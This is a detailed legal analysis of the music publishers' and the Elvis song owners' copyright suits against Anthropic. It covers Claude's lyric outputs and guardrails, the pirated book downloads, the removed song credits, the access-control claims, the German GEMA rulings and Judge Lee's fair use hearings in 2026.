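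A 2014 decision by the same appeals court, *Fox v. Dish*, gives Anthropic more support. Dish, a satellite television company, offered customers a recorder that could automatically save a whole evening of programs from the major networks. Dish decided how long the recordings would last, but the court still treated the customer who turned the feature on as the one who made the copies. Anthropic could argue that a user who asks for a lyric is likewise the one who makes the copy. But Dish had the networks' permission to transmit the programs, and the publishers say they never gave Anthropic permission to use their lyrics.

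The defense seems weakest for the Buddy Holly request. Copyright infringement does not require intent, so if the user who enters the prompt is always the infringer, someone who wanted an original tribute could be liable for copying "American Pie". The publishers argue in their motion that this would punish users for infringements "they never requested and could not control". Anthropic could answer that neither the user nor the company acted with volition, but a judge might be reluctant to accept that a copy has no direct infringer.

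According to PayAuthors, the publishers also argued in August that Anthropic's guardrails show that it controls what Claude produces, and therefore that it acts with volition. Control matters because it was one of the ways to meet the volition requirement in *Zillow*. But being able to stop a copy is different from causing it. The right and ability to stop infringement is part of the test for vicarious liability, a claim that the publishers have dropped. Under their argument, adding a filter would also, oddly, make a company look more responsible for whatever got past it. The selection of the training text seems a better basis for their case.

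### When the publishers' own investigators ask

Anthropic also says the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs they complain about. The publishers reply that an investigator's evidence is enough, and cite earlier cases in which courts accepted such evidence. In one, investigators had used a streaming device to access the plaintiffs' films and shows.

This dispute depends on the one about volition. If Anthropic makes the copy, the investigator is only documenting it, like someone who buys a counterfeit handbag to prove that a shop sells them. If the prompter makes the copy, the investigator made it as the publishers' agent, and a copyright owner can't infringe its own copyright. The output would then be evidence of what Claude could do, but no one would have infringed by producing it.

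The objection is stronger on the question of how often Claude produced lyrics for the public. The publishers say a linguistics expert, Robert Leonard, confirmed that the outputs their investigators obtained overlap with the lyrics. Those outputs are good evidence of what the tested versions of Claude could produce, but not of what ordinary users asked for.

If the Elvis plaintiffs tested Claude now, an output containing "Don't Be Cruel" would strengthen their complaint. But Anthropic could make the same objection if the plaintiffs' own investigator had typed the request.

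### Is it a bug that Anthropic has fixed?

When Anthropic opposed the publishers' request for an injunction in January 2024, it said that it had not designed Claude to output copyrighted material, that it had always used guardrails to prevent this, and that any failure was a bug.

This explanation helps Anthropic, but it is not a complete defense. An infringer can be liable without meaning to copy, just as a publisher can be liable for printing a stolen chapter that it believed was original. But an unintended output is weaker evidence that Anthropic trained Claude to supply lyrics. It also makes willful infringement harder to prove, at least until the company learns about the bug.

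By August 2024 the publishers were asking the court to make Anthropic "maintain its already-implemented guardrails". At a hearing that November, Judge Lee strongly recommended that the two sides agree on this, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"* (2024). They signed an agreement on December 30, and she approved it on January 2, 2025.

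In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Anthropic agreed to keep the guardrails on its existing models and apply them consistently to new ones. It may change the guardrails as long as they don't become materially less effective. If the publishers notify Anthropic that Claude is still producing their lyrics, the company must investigate and then say in detail how and when it will address the problem, or state clearly that it won't. The publishers can also ask the judge to step in quickly.

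The agreement has no numerical standard for effectiveness, and Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing. TheLawyerMag's *The deal settles part of the suit filed by publishers* reports that Anthropic's spokesperson said at the time that Claude "isn't designed to be used for copyright infringement", while the publishers called the deal "a positive step forward". PYMNTS's *Anthropic reaches agreement with music publishers over AI copyright dispute* reports that Anthropic said the safeguards were in place before the suit. The notice procedure covers only songs that those publishers own or control, so the owners of the Elvis songs can't use it, though they may benefit from the same filters.

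In its April 2026 brief, Anthropic said that it had long used guardrails and had later strengthened them. In September, according to PayAuthors, it cited expert analysis that the current guardrails are "extremely effective". So the company, which first called any lyrics in Claude's outputs a bug, now says it has largely fixed the bug.

PayAuthors' summary gives no success rate for the guardrails. A useful report of the test would include how many songs and requests the expert tried, and whether rewrites, as well as verbatim lyrics, counted as failures. If users made a million requests that would otherwise produce protected lyrics, guardrails that stopped 99.9 percent of them would still let a thousand through.

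Better guardrails can't undo earlier infringement. Statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed, so if Anthropic is the direct infringer, one infringing output of each song in 2023 could be enough for an award on all 499 songs.

The publishers say Anthropic added its copyright guardrails only after they sued, according to PayAuthors. That fits poorly with an argument they made in 2025. Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers* describes how they relied on guardrails from before the suit to argue that Anthropic knew what its users were doing. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic had some guardrails before October 2023 and added most of them later. The publishers may also have learned more from Anthropic's records since 2025.

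They also quote Dario Amodei, who said publicly that "everyone agrees the models shouldn't be verbatim outputting copyrighted content" and testified that doing so is against the law. These statements make it hard for Anthropic to defend verbatim outputs as fair use. They are much weaker evidence about who is responsible, since Amodei could believe that such an output is illegal and that the user is the one breaking the law.

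### The claims over users' infringement

The publishers' original 2023 complaint also accused Anthropic of contributory and vicarious infringement, in case the court decided that users make the copies. Both claims depend on direct infringement by a user.

Judge Lee dismissed both claims in March 2025 but let the publishers try again. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability, DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025) explains that the publishers had not specifically alleged that third parties infringed or that Anthropic knew of any such infringement. As Loeb & Loeb put it, allegations that unidentified users might ask for lyrics were not enough. But the publishers had adequately alleged that Anthropic had a direct financial interest in the infringement.

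In their amended complaint, the publishers alleged that while developing its guardrails, Anthropic had collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, including answers that copied the publishers' lyrics, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*. If so, real users had received the lyrics and Anthropic had records of it.

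This time Judge Lee let both claims proceed. In her October 2025 ruling, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee rejects Anthropic's motion to dismiss parts of Concord Music's complaint* (2025), she found it plausible that Anthropic had the necessary knowledge. On vicarious infringement, she cited the allegation that the company "is paid every time" users request the publishers' lyrics and again when its software interface returns them. At that stage she had to assume these allegations were true.

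Anthropic says the publishers dropped both claims the night before it filed its April 2026 brief. It asked the judge to rule in its favor on them. The publishers also withdrew their vicarious claim in the second case. Wieduwilt, who writes about AI and the music business, attributes that withdrawal to a Supreme Court ruling, *Cox v. Sony*. In *Cox*, record companies sued an internet provider over customers who pirated music. The Court held that a company is not liable merely for providing a service to the public while knowing some people will use it to infringe. The company must intend the service to be used for infringement.

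*Cox* concerned contributory infringement, and it undermines the theory that worked for the publishers in 2025, when they used Anthropic's guardrails to show that the company knew about infringing users. But a company that builds guardrails to stop infringement can cite them as evidence that it doesn't intend any.

The publishers' case over outputs now depends on proving that Anthropic itself makes the copies. Anthropic's 2025 argument that the publishers had not identified infringing users complements its 2026 argument that only users could be the direct infringers. If the court accepts the second argument, the publishers could sue the users, but they would have to find them first, and each user would probably have little money or be liable for only a few lyrics.

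### Do newer versions of Claude still produce lyrics?

In later suits, Anthropic has started to argue that the output claims rely on old examples or on none. In August 2026 it told the court that the second publishers' complaint, over roughly 21,000 works, did not include "even a single example" of an infringing output. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* reports that the company wanted the judge to dismiss the output claim permanently because the publishers had had years to find an example. Law360 reports that the court dismissed the publishers' claims in November but allowed the publishers to amend them.

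BMG provided six examples of Claude producing lyrics. According to Anthropic, all six come from a 2023 declaration by the investigator in the first publishers' case (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the judge to dismiss BMG's output claim for every Claude model released after that case began, and pointed out that BMG says the later models have stronger guardrails. Anthropic did not ask her to dismiss the output claim for older models or BMG's claims about copying for training. The judge will hear the motion on February 24, 2027.

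The Elvis plaintiffs are open to the same attack. Their best evidence about a recent model is the exchange they took from Round Hill's complaint. It concerns a version released long after 2023, but it doesn't involve any of their songs.

### The songs rewritten "for a modern audience"

Round Hill says Claude was asked to rewrite three of its songs "for a modern audience" and then commented on the results. Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill is suing Suno and Anthropic for up to $1B apiece* quotes the comment, in which Claude wrote that the rewrites stayed very close to the originals, with the same structure, lightly reworded hooks and full sets of verses. Claude added that this was "edging past 'inspired by' into reproducing the copyrighted song".

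Claude's statement is weak evidence, even though it sounds like a confession. A language model writes a plausible continuation of the conversation, so the wording of the conversation influences what it says. If the user had just asked whether the rewrites were too close, Claude may have been more likely to agree that they were. The words "keep landing" suggest several attempts, so the rest of the exchange matters. Claude might also give a different opinion of the same lyrics if someone asked again.

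The comment also mixes elements that copyright protects with elements it may not. Many songs have a verse, a chorus and a bridge, so sharing that structure proves little. Reusing the distinctive words of a hook is much more serious. Claude wrote that the rewrites came close to reproducing the songs "even when the words are swapped out", but a lyric consists of words, so a court would ask what remained of the original after the swap. A rewrite could still infringe if it paraphrased the original line by line, but not if it was a new song on the same theme.

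Judges and juries can make that comparison without Claude's opinion. Round Hill would do better to present each rewrite beside the original lyric, include the complete conversation, and identify the exact version of Claude. If the test produced similar copies several times, Anthropic would find it harder to dismiss them as an accident. Claude's comment might still help Round Hill show that the guardrails failed, since Claude apparently described the problem and delivered the rewrites anyway, but that argument also depends on whether the rewrites were too close to the originals.

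### Are the model's weights a copy?

The owners of the Elvis songs also allege that each Claude model contains unauthorized copies. If they are right, Anthropic could not blame its users for those copies, because it trains the models and stores the weights itself. Guardrails would not remove the copies either, because a filter can stop Claude from showing a user the words of "All Shook Up" but doesn't delete any lyrics stored in the weights.

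Anthropic says a finished model does not store its training texts. The most important ruling against that view came in a German case against its competitor OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for more than 100,000 composers, songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI in November 2024 over the lyrics of nine German songs. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that both the lyrics memorized in the models and the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright, according to AFP's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* (2025).

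The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes the court's finding that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models". The court also found that extracting them had not required deceptive prompting. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* explains the reasoning. The matching passages were too long and complex to be a coincidence, so the court concluded that the models must contain the texts. It did not need to determine how memorization happens. It was enough that someone could make the work perceptible again with suitable tools, much as a computer turns a compressed file back into a picture.

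German law has an exception that lets people copy texts to analyze them by computer. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, says the Munich court applied it to the copies developers make while preparing training data, but not to training the model itself. According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the court ruled that neither storing the lyrics in the model nor reproducing them in its output was permissible. OpenAI had argued, as Anthropic does, that users alone are responsible for outputs. CMS reports that the court rejected this argument and held OpenAI responsible as the models' developer and provider.

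The ruling is not final. The case is pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. The first court decided not to refer the matter to the European Court of Justice, as Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) notes, so the case has not produced a ruling that settles the question for the whole European Union.

The Munich court took a similar view on July 31, 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared memorization to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds a recognizable copy. The court also considered US fair use law at length and found that Suno's copying for training in the United States infringed. The ruling contradicts a British court's view of AI models in the picture agency Getty's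 case against Stability AI. The Suno judgment isn't final either.

None of these rulings binds Judge Lee, and whether the weights contain copies is less decisive under US law. OpenAI had to fit its copying into one of the specific exceptions in German law, whereas Anthropic can argue fair use even if the weights contain copies. Judge Alsup assumed that Claude had memorized the authors' books and still found the training fair. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria did not analyze whether weights are copies, and considered memorization only for its effect on the market, according to Taylor Wessing.

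The German reasoning could still help copyright owners who have outputs containing their lyrics. The Munich judges inferred from ChatGPT's outputs that the lyrics were in the models. Concord and the other publishers could ask Judge Lee to draw the same inference about the versions of Claude that recited their 499 songs. The Elvis plaintiffs would first need outputs of their own, or an expert who could examine the models for Presley's songs.

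## How does Anthropic answer the claims about pirated copies, access controls and removed credits?

If Judge Lee rules that training on lyrics is fair use, Anthropic could still owe money for how it obtained them. Courts judge each use separately, so a judge can find that training on a lyric was fair but that copying it from a pirate library was infringement. Getting past a paywall can violate section 1201 even if the copying that follows is fair. The claim over removed credits depends more on fair use, because the plaintiffs have to connect the removal to an infringement.

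### The pirated books

Judge Alsup described the downloads in his June 2025 ruling in the authors' case. In early 2021, Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 unauthorized copies of books. That June he downloaded at least five million more from Library Genesis (LibGen). In July 2022 the company added at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic could have bought many of these books, but Dario Amodei wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog". The company later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

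Anthropic defended the downloads as the first step in training. It argued that if training was a fair use, so was getting the books, wherever they came from. But Anthropic never trained on many of the books, and it kept copies even after deciding not to train on them. Its staff meant to keep them indefinitely, for whatever purpose might come up.

Judge Alsup concluded that building this central library was a separate use and was not transformative. He found that all four fair use factors weighed against Anthropic. On market harm, he reasoned that each pirated copy replaced one that Anthropic would otherwise have had to buy.

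The judge approved of the library of scanned books because Anthropic had paid for the printed copies and destroyed them, so each digital copy replaced a paper one. He objected more to taking books without paying than to keeping a collection. He also doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the book at once and then deleted it. He wrote that such piracy was "inherently, irredeemably infringing". That remark went further than the case required, since Anthropic had not deleted its pirated copies.

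Judge Chhabria took a more forgiving view in the Meta case two days later. He considered the downloading together with its eventual purpose, training, and found that Meta's copying was fair use. Anthropic would do better if Judge Lee took the same approach, but it would still need to explain the books it kept and never trained on.

### What did the authors' settlement cover?

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported that the authors' claims over the pirated copies headed toward trial after the ruling. Anthropic could have owed more than $72 billion at $150,000, the top rate for willful infringement, for each of the 482,460 books the settlement eventually covered. The two sides agreed to settle for $1.5 billion in August 2025.

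Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026, in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The payment is about $3,000 per book before costs and fees, four times the ordinary statutory minimum of $750. By April, rights holders had claimed 91.3 percent of the books, and the owners of 1,802 books had opted out in time. The authors' lawyers asked for $187.5 million in fees and got $101.6 million.

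In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past pirating and copying of the listed books, including copying for training. They kept any claims about Claude's outputs and about anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025. Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate libraries, and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. The music suits presumably create such a duty, since those files are evidence.

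The approval order records no admission of wrongdoing by Anthropic. The judge weighed the risks of a trial but did not decide who would have won. She quoted Judge Alsup's earlier opinion that the authors had "a strong case on the downloading" but were not certain to succeed. Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Judge Alsup's ruling on the central library.

The settlement probably leaves the owners of the Elvis songs free to sue. It covers people who own the right to reproduce a listed book, and the owner of "Don't Be Cruel" doesn't usually own that right for a biography that quotes the song. A songbook could be more complicated if the same company owned the rights to both the book and the songs in it.

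Anthropic stated in the settlement that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. If that is correct, the public versions of Claude were not trained on any lyrics in those datasets, which helps Anthropic against the accusation that it trained Claude on pirated songbooks. But it also makes the library of pirated copies harder to defend, because Anthropic can't easily say that it kept them for training if it never used them to train a product.

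The settlement also suggests roughly what a defendant might pay to avoid a trial over such claims. At $3,000 each, 274 songs would come to $822,000. The Elvis plaintiffs would want more, and could argue that a famous song is worth more than an average book.

### From books to songbooks

In September 2025, a magistrate judge in the music publishers' first suit ordered Anthropic to give them the text of its LibGen and PiLiMi datasets, catalog information about the files, and the unredacted briefs from the authors' case, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026). The publishers could then search the text for their own lyrics.

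They then asked to add a piracy claim to that suit, but Judge Lee refused in October 2025, after nearly two years of litigation. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) explains that with this claim, they could still win on the downloads even if Judge Lee agreed with Judge Alsup and ruled against them on training.

The publishers filed their second suit three months later. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026), they accuse Anthropic, Amodei and Mann of using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to take books of lyrics and sheet music from the two pirate libraries. BitTorrent programs normally send pieces of a file to other users while downloading it, so a copyright owner can accuse a downloader of distributing copies as well as making them. Arguing that training is fair use would be a weak defense against a claim of distributing pirated books.

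Other music companies have made similar allegations. BMG alleges that Anthropic pirated its compositions, cleaned the text and used it to train Claude. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell accuse the company and two founders of having "unlawfully acquired troves" of their songs. The Elvis owners also rely on the LibGen downloads. They could ask for the same data the publishers received and search it for a few lines of "All Shook Up" to see whether the song is there.

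In August 2026 Anthropic asked Judge Lee to dismiss parts of the second publishers' case, but not the claims over torrenting or training. Music Business Worldwide says the company still contests both. Anthropic was probably right not to attack the torrenting claim at that stage, because the judge would have had to assume that the downloads happened as alleged, and Judge Alsup had already refused to excuse the same downloads. Anthropic will do better if it can show that few of the publishers' songs were in the files, or persuade Judge Lee to treat downloading and training as one use.

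### Is Amodei personally liable?

The publishers sued Amodei for direct infringement by torrenting and for contributory infringement. The contributory claim became more important after the Supreme Court decided *Cox* in March 2026. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the publishers responded by moving that claim from Anthropic to Amodei and Mann. *Cox* requires intent, and it is easier to argue that a person who orders a download intends the copying than that a company intends whatever its users do with a chatbot.

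Amodei asked Judge Lee to dismiss only the direct claim. His lawyers wrote that the complaint has nearly 200 paragraphs on copying by other people but "asserts zero facts of any unlawful copying by Dr. Amodei himself". They argued that if he did anything wrong, it would be contributory infringement.

The publishers answered on August 31 that a chief executive is directly liable for copying he authorizes or directs, and alleged that Amodei told employees to torrent from both libraries. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) summarizes both sides. The publishers' argument is reasonable, since courts in the western states generally hold corporate officers personally responsible for wrongs they direct. Amodei can reply that this rule makes him responsible for the company's infringement but doesn't mean he did the copying himself.

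The dispute may not change the total award much. Courts count statutory damages once per work when defendants are jointly liable, so adding Amodei would give the publishers another person to collect from without adding a second award for each song. The Elvis owners, who did not sue Amodei, could still use evidence about what he approved to argue that the company infringed willfully.

### What did the judge dismiss on November 4?

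Judge Lee was due to hear both motions on November 4, 2026. That day, Law360 reports, the court dismissed the publishers' claims against Anthropic and Amodei over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint. Law360's summary does not list the dismissed claims or give the reasons.

The motions suggest a narrower result than the headline that Anthropic and its chief executive beat the "lyric infringement claims". Anthropic had challenged the claims over Claude's outputs and over removed credits, and Amodei had challenged the direct torrenting claim against him. Judges usually rule on the claims a motion challenges. If Judge Lee did so here, the publishers can still pursue Anthropic over torrenting and training, and Amodei for contributory infringement.

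The judge's reasons probably resemble at least some of the arguments in the motions: no example of an infringing output, no adequate account of how Anthropic removed credits from the publishers' works, and no copying by Amodei himself. The order may rest on other grounds, however. Anthropic had asked her to dismiss the output claim permanently, but she allowed the publishers to amend it. They can try to repair the claim by adding outputs that contain their lyrics. No amended complaint had been reported by early December.

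The Elvis owners also allege that Claude still produces near-copies of their songs. A dismissal for lack of output examples would give them a reason to support that allegation with specific examples. A dismissal of the claim against Amodei would not affect the Elvis owners.

### Did Anthropic strip out the songwriters' names?

The Elvis owners also accuse Anthropic of removing copyright management information, such as Otis Blackwell's name from the lyrics of "Don't Be Cruel". They reportedly say the company tested three programs for extracting text from web pages and chose Newspaper because it stripped song credits. Other music companies make similar allegations, including BMG, which says Anthropic cleaned its data with extraction tools that removed this information.

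Electron Libre's *Anthropic is making its mark after removing the creators' branding* describes a version of the removed-credits claim based partly on Anthropic's internal messages. According to the complaint it discusses, the company's executives compared several tools and rejected one for leaving in too much "useless junk", which in the example they looked at included a rights holder's name and a "© 2019" notice. They allegedly preferred a tool that was better at removing footers and copyright notices.

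Section 1202 requires proof of two mental states, which lawyers call double scienter. The defendant must have removed the credit intentionally, and must have known, or had reasonable grounds to know, that removing it would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal an infringement. The second requirement also applies to a defendant who distributes works knowing that someone has removed their credits.

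The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, applied the rule strictly in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018). Two photographers sued a company whose real estate listing software dropped identifying data from their pictures. They lost because they had no evidence that the company knew this would lead to infringement. The possibility that someone might use an unlabeled picture without permission was not enough.

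The messages about extraction tools would give the song owners better evidence than the photographers had. If the staff looked at a copyright notice and chose a program that would remove it, they removed such notices on purpose. It is less clear that they did so to hide an infringement. Newspaper is a free program that extracts article text from news pages, and a developer might use it just to get rid of menus and footers. Calling a notice junk suggests that the staff thought it was useless for training, which would give them a reason to remove it other than concealment.

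The song owners could reply that removing the notices concealed the copying, whatever else the staff wanted. If Claude had learned each lyric with its notice attached, it might have repeated the notice too, and users would have seen who owned the song. This argument seems plausible for lyrics that Claude recites, but it is weaker for copies that never leave Anthropic's servers, because no outsider would have seen the notice anyway.

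According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, Judge Lee dismissed the claim over removed credits in the first publishers' case in March 2025 because the publishers had not specifically alleged that Anthropic intentionally removed anything from their works. They amended the claim, and she let it proceed that October. Courthouse News' *Judge denies AI company's move to toss music copyright claims* (2025) reports that she thought it reasonable to infer that Anthropic knew removing the credits would conceal infringement. At that stage, she was still assuming that the allegations were true.

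At summary judgment the publishers need evidence. Anthropic argued in April 2026 that they had not shown that it removed any credits, according to PayAuthors' summary of its brief. A general preference for a certain tool doesn't prove that the tool ever processed a page with a particular song on it. The Elvis owners would face the same problem for each of their 274 songs. Some of the alleged sources may not help them, since YouTube subtitles seldom include the writers' names. And if the people who assembled a public dataset had already removed the credits, Anthropic removed nothing when it downloaded the dataset.

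In the second publishers' case, Anthropic argued that section 1202 applies only when credits are removed from a complete work, which for a song means the whole musical composition, and that the publishers never alleged it possessed those compositions. The argument fits lyrics web pages, which have words but no music, better than it fits the pirated books. Sheet music normally contains the whole composition, and the publishers say Anthropic torrented books of it.

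### How much does the GitHub ruling help?

In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers accused the makers of an AI coding model of removing copyright information from their code. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of those claims on September 16, 2026. Anthropic told Judge Lee about the decision the next day and offered to file a short brief about it, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

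Anthropic relied on the Ninth Circuit's decision again in October when it asked Judge Lee to dismiss BMG's claim. According to PayAuthors' account of the motion, the Ninth Circuit treated a language model's outputs as new works from which nobody had removed copyright information. By that reasoning, a model that writes out a chorus without the credits has not removed them from an existing copy. Judge Lee has to follow the Ninth Circuit, so the decision should help Anthropic against claims that Claude gave users lyrics without the credits.

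It helps much less against the allegation about extraction tools. The song owners say that Anthropic took a page with a notice on it and saved the same words in a new file without the notice. That file would have been made before training and would not be a new work written by a model. Anthropic seems to recognize the difference, because it argued separately that BMG had not plausibly alleged removal during training or the required double scienter.

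Anthropic could also defeat this claim through fair use. After finding that Meta's training was fair use, Judge Chhabria rejected the authors' section 1202 claim in the same case, reasoning that Meta could not have been concealing an infringement if its copying did not infringe. Anthropic cited the Meta litigation in its August motion. The argument would be weaker if the removed credits concealed something other than training, such as a pirated download or a lyric that Claude gave to a user.

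### What counts as an access control on a web page?

Anthropic has not yet publicly answered the Elvis owners' allegations about logins, paywalls and CAPTCHAs. Under section 1201, a measure controls access to a work if getting to the work requires applying information, a process or a treatment with the copyright owner's authority. A password is the obvious example.

Anthropic's best answer on access controls may depend on how each site worked. A page that sends nothing until the visitor logs in controls access in the ordinary sense. Some paywalls send the whole text to the browser and cover it with a payment prompt, which a crawler that reads the underlying text may never encounter. A company could argue that it did not circumvent anything in that case. It could argue something similar if it opened an account and scraped the pages with a valid password, though it might then be breaking its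 contract with the site.

Courts have considered some of these barriers. In 2007 a federal judge in Los Angeles found that Ticketmaster was likely to succeed in arguing that its CAPTCHA was an access control. By contrast, a New York judge ruled against the publisher Ziff Davis in its suit against OpenAI over robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask crawlers to stay away. The judge compared the file to a keep-off-the-grass sign.

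A site's terms of use can also forbid scraping, but they don't physically stop a crawler. Sony and Warner say that scraping lyrics from Musixmatch violated its user agreement, according to Fortune (2026). That may show that Anthropic had no permission, but not that it bypassed a barrier. The Elvis owners therefore need to identify the barrier and show how Anthropic's software got past it.

Videos raise a further difficulty because section 1201 treats access controls and copy controls differently. It bans circumventing an access control. If a measure restricts only copying, the law bans dealing in tools to defeat it, but not the act of defeating it. When anyone can watch a video for free, a defendant can argue that a lock on the underlying file restricts only saving it. The site's owner can reply that watching a stream is different from getting access to the file.

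Anthropic might also argue that a barrier on one site doesn't control access to a lyric that is free on dozens of others. In a 2004 case about printer software, an appeals court in Ohio reasoned similarly that a lock on the back door doesn't control access to a house with an unlocked front door. The Elvis owners could answer that each licensed site controls access to its own copy of the lyric. In the printer case, buyers could read the same copy of the software without getting past the lock.

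Fair use gives Anthropic less protection against the access-control claim. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, a 2010 case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, the Ninth Circuit held that circumventing an access control can be unlawful even if it leads to no infringement. The court did not decide whether fair use could ever be a defense to such a claim. Anthropic could raise that defense, but it has no Ninth Circuit ruling in its favor.

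The facts may help Anthropic more. If a lyric came from Common Crawl, another organization's crawler visited the page, and Anthropic only downloaded the archive. That crawler mostly collects pages that any visitor can open. Common Crawl is the plaintiffs' easiest explanation of how Claude learned "A Little Less Conversation," but it fits their section 1201 claim poorly unless they find evidence that Anthropic used its own software on a protected site.

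### Which defenses would the Elvis case test for the first time?

Anthropic has already lost a ruling on its fair use defense of the pirated library. It has argued against the claim about removed credits in two rounds of the first publishers' case, and those arguments are now before Judge Lee again on a full record. Its defense to the section 1201 claim appears to be new, but the first ruling on it may come from another case, because Richard Busch filed the same claim earlier for Round Hill and Reservoir.

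Anthropic may also argue that the Elvis owners sued too late. Copyright suits generally must be filed within three years, and Anthropic has invoked that limit against authors who opted out of the settlement, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*. Anthropic downloaded the LibGen books in 2021 and the PiLiMi books in 2022, more than four years before the Elvis suit. In the western states, however, the three years generally start when the owner discovers the infringement or reasonably should have. The Elvis owners could say they had no way of knowing about the downloads until the authors' case exposed them. Anthropic would find it harder to use the limit against claims over copies it made for recent versions of Claude.

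## How have the arguments fared before the judge, and what would a ruling mean for the Elvis case?

Judge Lee does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026 on whether training Claude on lyrics was fair use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists her opinion as pending. She heard arguments from Anthropic and the publishers on October 21 and October 30. Her remarks seemed to favor Anthropic at the first hearing and go against it at the second.

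Her ruling will not decide the Elvis case, because the Elvis plaintiffs are not parties to the publishers' suit. It could still affect them a good deal, especially if Anthropic loses or an appeals court takes up the question.

### What happened on October 21?

The first hearing lasted all day. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that Sonal Mehta argued for Anthropic that training is transformative and leads to new content. She said training helps Claude understand language for work in science, business and education, and that the publishers had identified no specific market harm from Claude or any other large language model. The other models matter because courts ask what would happen if everyone copied as the defendant did.

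Matt Oppenheim, for the publishers, said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months, and that AI-written material could crowd the market. The publishers need usage records like these to argue market dilution, but the number is modest, at about 650 requests a day. Universal told investors that people upload 60,000 AI tracks a day. Even if every request had led to a released song, those songs would have made up about 1 percent of the uploads, and many requests were presumably for private uses such as birthday verses. But the figure covers only one chatbot, and the current rate could be much higher if the six months came early in Claude's history.

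Judge Lee asked the publishers to explain how Claude's ability to write lyrics supports their claim that demand for their songs is under threat. This is a weak point in their case, because Claude could write thousands of decent love songs without anyone listening less to existing ones.

Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that the judge "appeared open" to Anthropic's defense and said that AI-produced "mash-up" lyrics, presumably ones that combine pieces of existing songs, might be fair use. If some outputs that borrow from protected lyrics are fair use, Anthropic can more easily defend the training that made them possible. The remark does not help Anthropic defend outputs that repeat a whole song.

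### How could the judge divide the case?

Law360 also reports that the judge asked how to "slice and dice" the case. The publishers want a ruling that Anthropic infringed, and Anthropic wants a ruling that its use was fair or did not infringe. The judge can grant parts of each request, or she can refuse both if the outcome depends on disputed facts and leave fair use for a trial.

The judge could separate training from outputs, as Anthropic wants, and find the training fair use while letting the publishers pursue the lyrics that Claude reproduced. The same approach would hurt the Elvis plaintiffs if a court applied it to their suit, because their complaint reportedly contains no output with a Presley lyric. Their infringement claim would then rest mostly on the copies from pirated books.

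The judge could also distinguish between versions of Claude. Anthropic says its current guardrails are much stronger than its early ones, so it might lose on the 2023 models but win on recent ones. Such a split would help the publishers, whose investigators collected outputs early. The Elvis plaintiffs sued in 2026 and rely on an example from a recent version, so they would need new evidence about the old models.

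The judge could also treat pretraining and fine-tuning differently. If the records show that Anthropic's staff chose lyrics for fine-tuning, the judge could excuse the bulk collection of web text but still find the copies used for fine-tuning unfair. The Elvis plaintiffs would then have to show that Anthropic used Presley's songs in fine-tuning.

### What happened on October 30?

The court had set aside the second hearing for the remaining motions about expert witnesses, according to PayAuthors. In such a motion, one side asks the judge to exclude the other side's expert as unreliable. These motions could matter a lot because Anthropic relies on experts for its claims about lyric searches and guardrails. Without that evidence, the company might have little to offer on market harm beyond Universal's statement to investors.

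The discussion evidently covered more than the experts. Law360 reports that Judge Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said her "overarching concern" was the lack of clear answers about the categories of output. She may have wanted clearer categories from both sides, not just Anthropic.

The judge may have been objecting to Anthropic citing some of Claude's outputs as evidence about training while asking her to disregard others.

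The judge's remarks at the two hearings are consistent. She can think that mash-ups might be fair use and still be annoyed that nobody will tell her how many of the disputed outputs are mash-ups, because without that number she can't say how much of the case that view would resolve.

A judge's questions at a hearing are poor predictors of the ruling. Judges often press the side they are inclined to favor, to see whether its argument holds up. At a May 2025 hearing in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria told Meta's lawyers that he didn't understand how the company's copying could be fair use, but he ruled for Meta eight weeks later.

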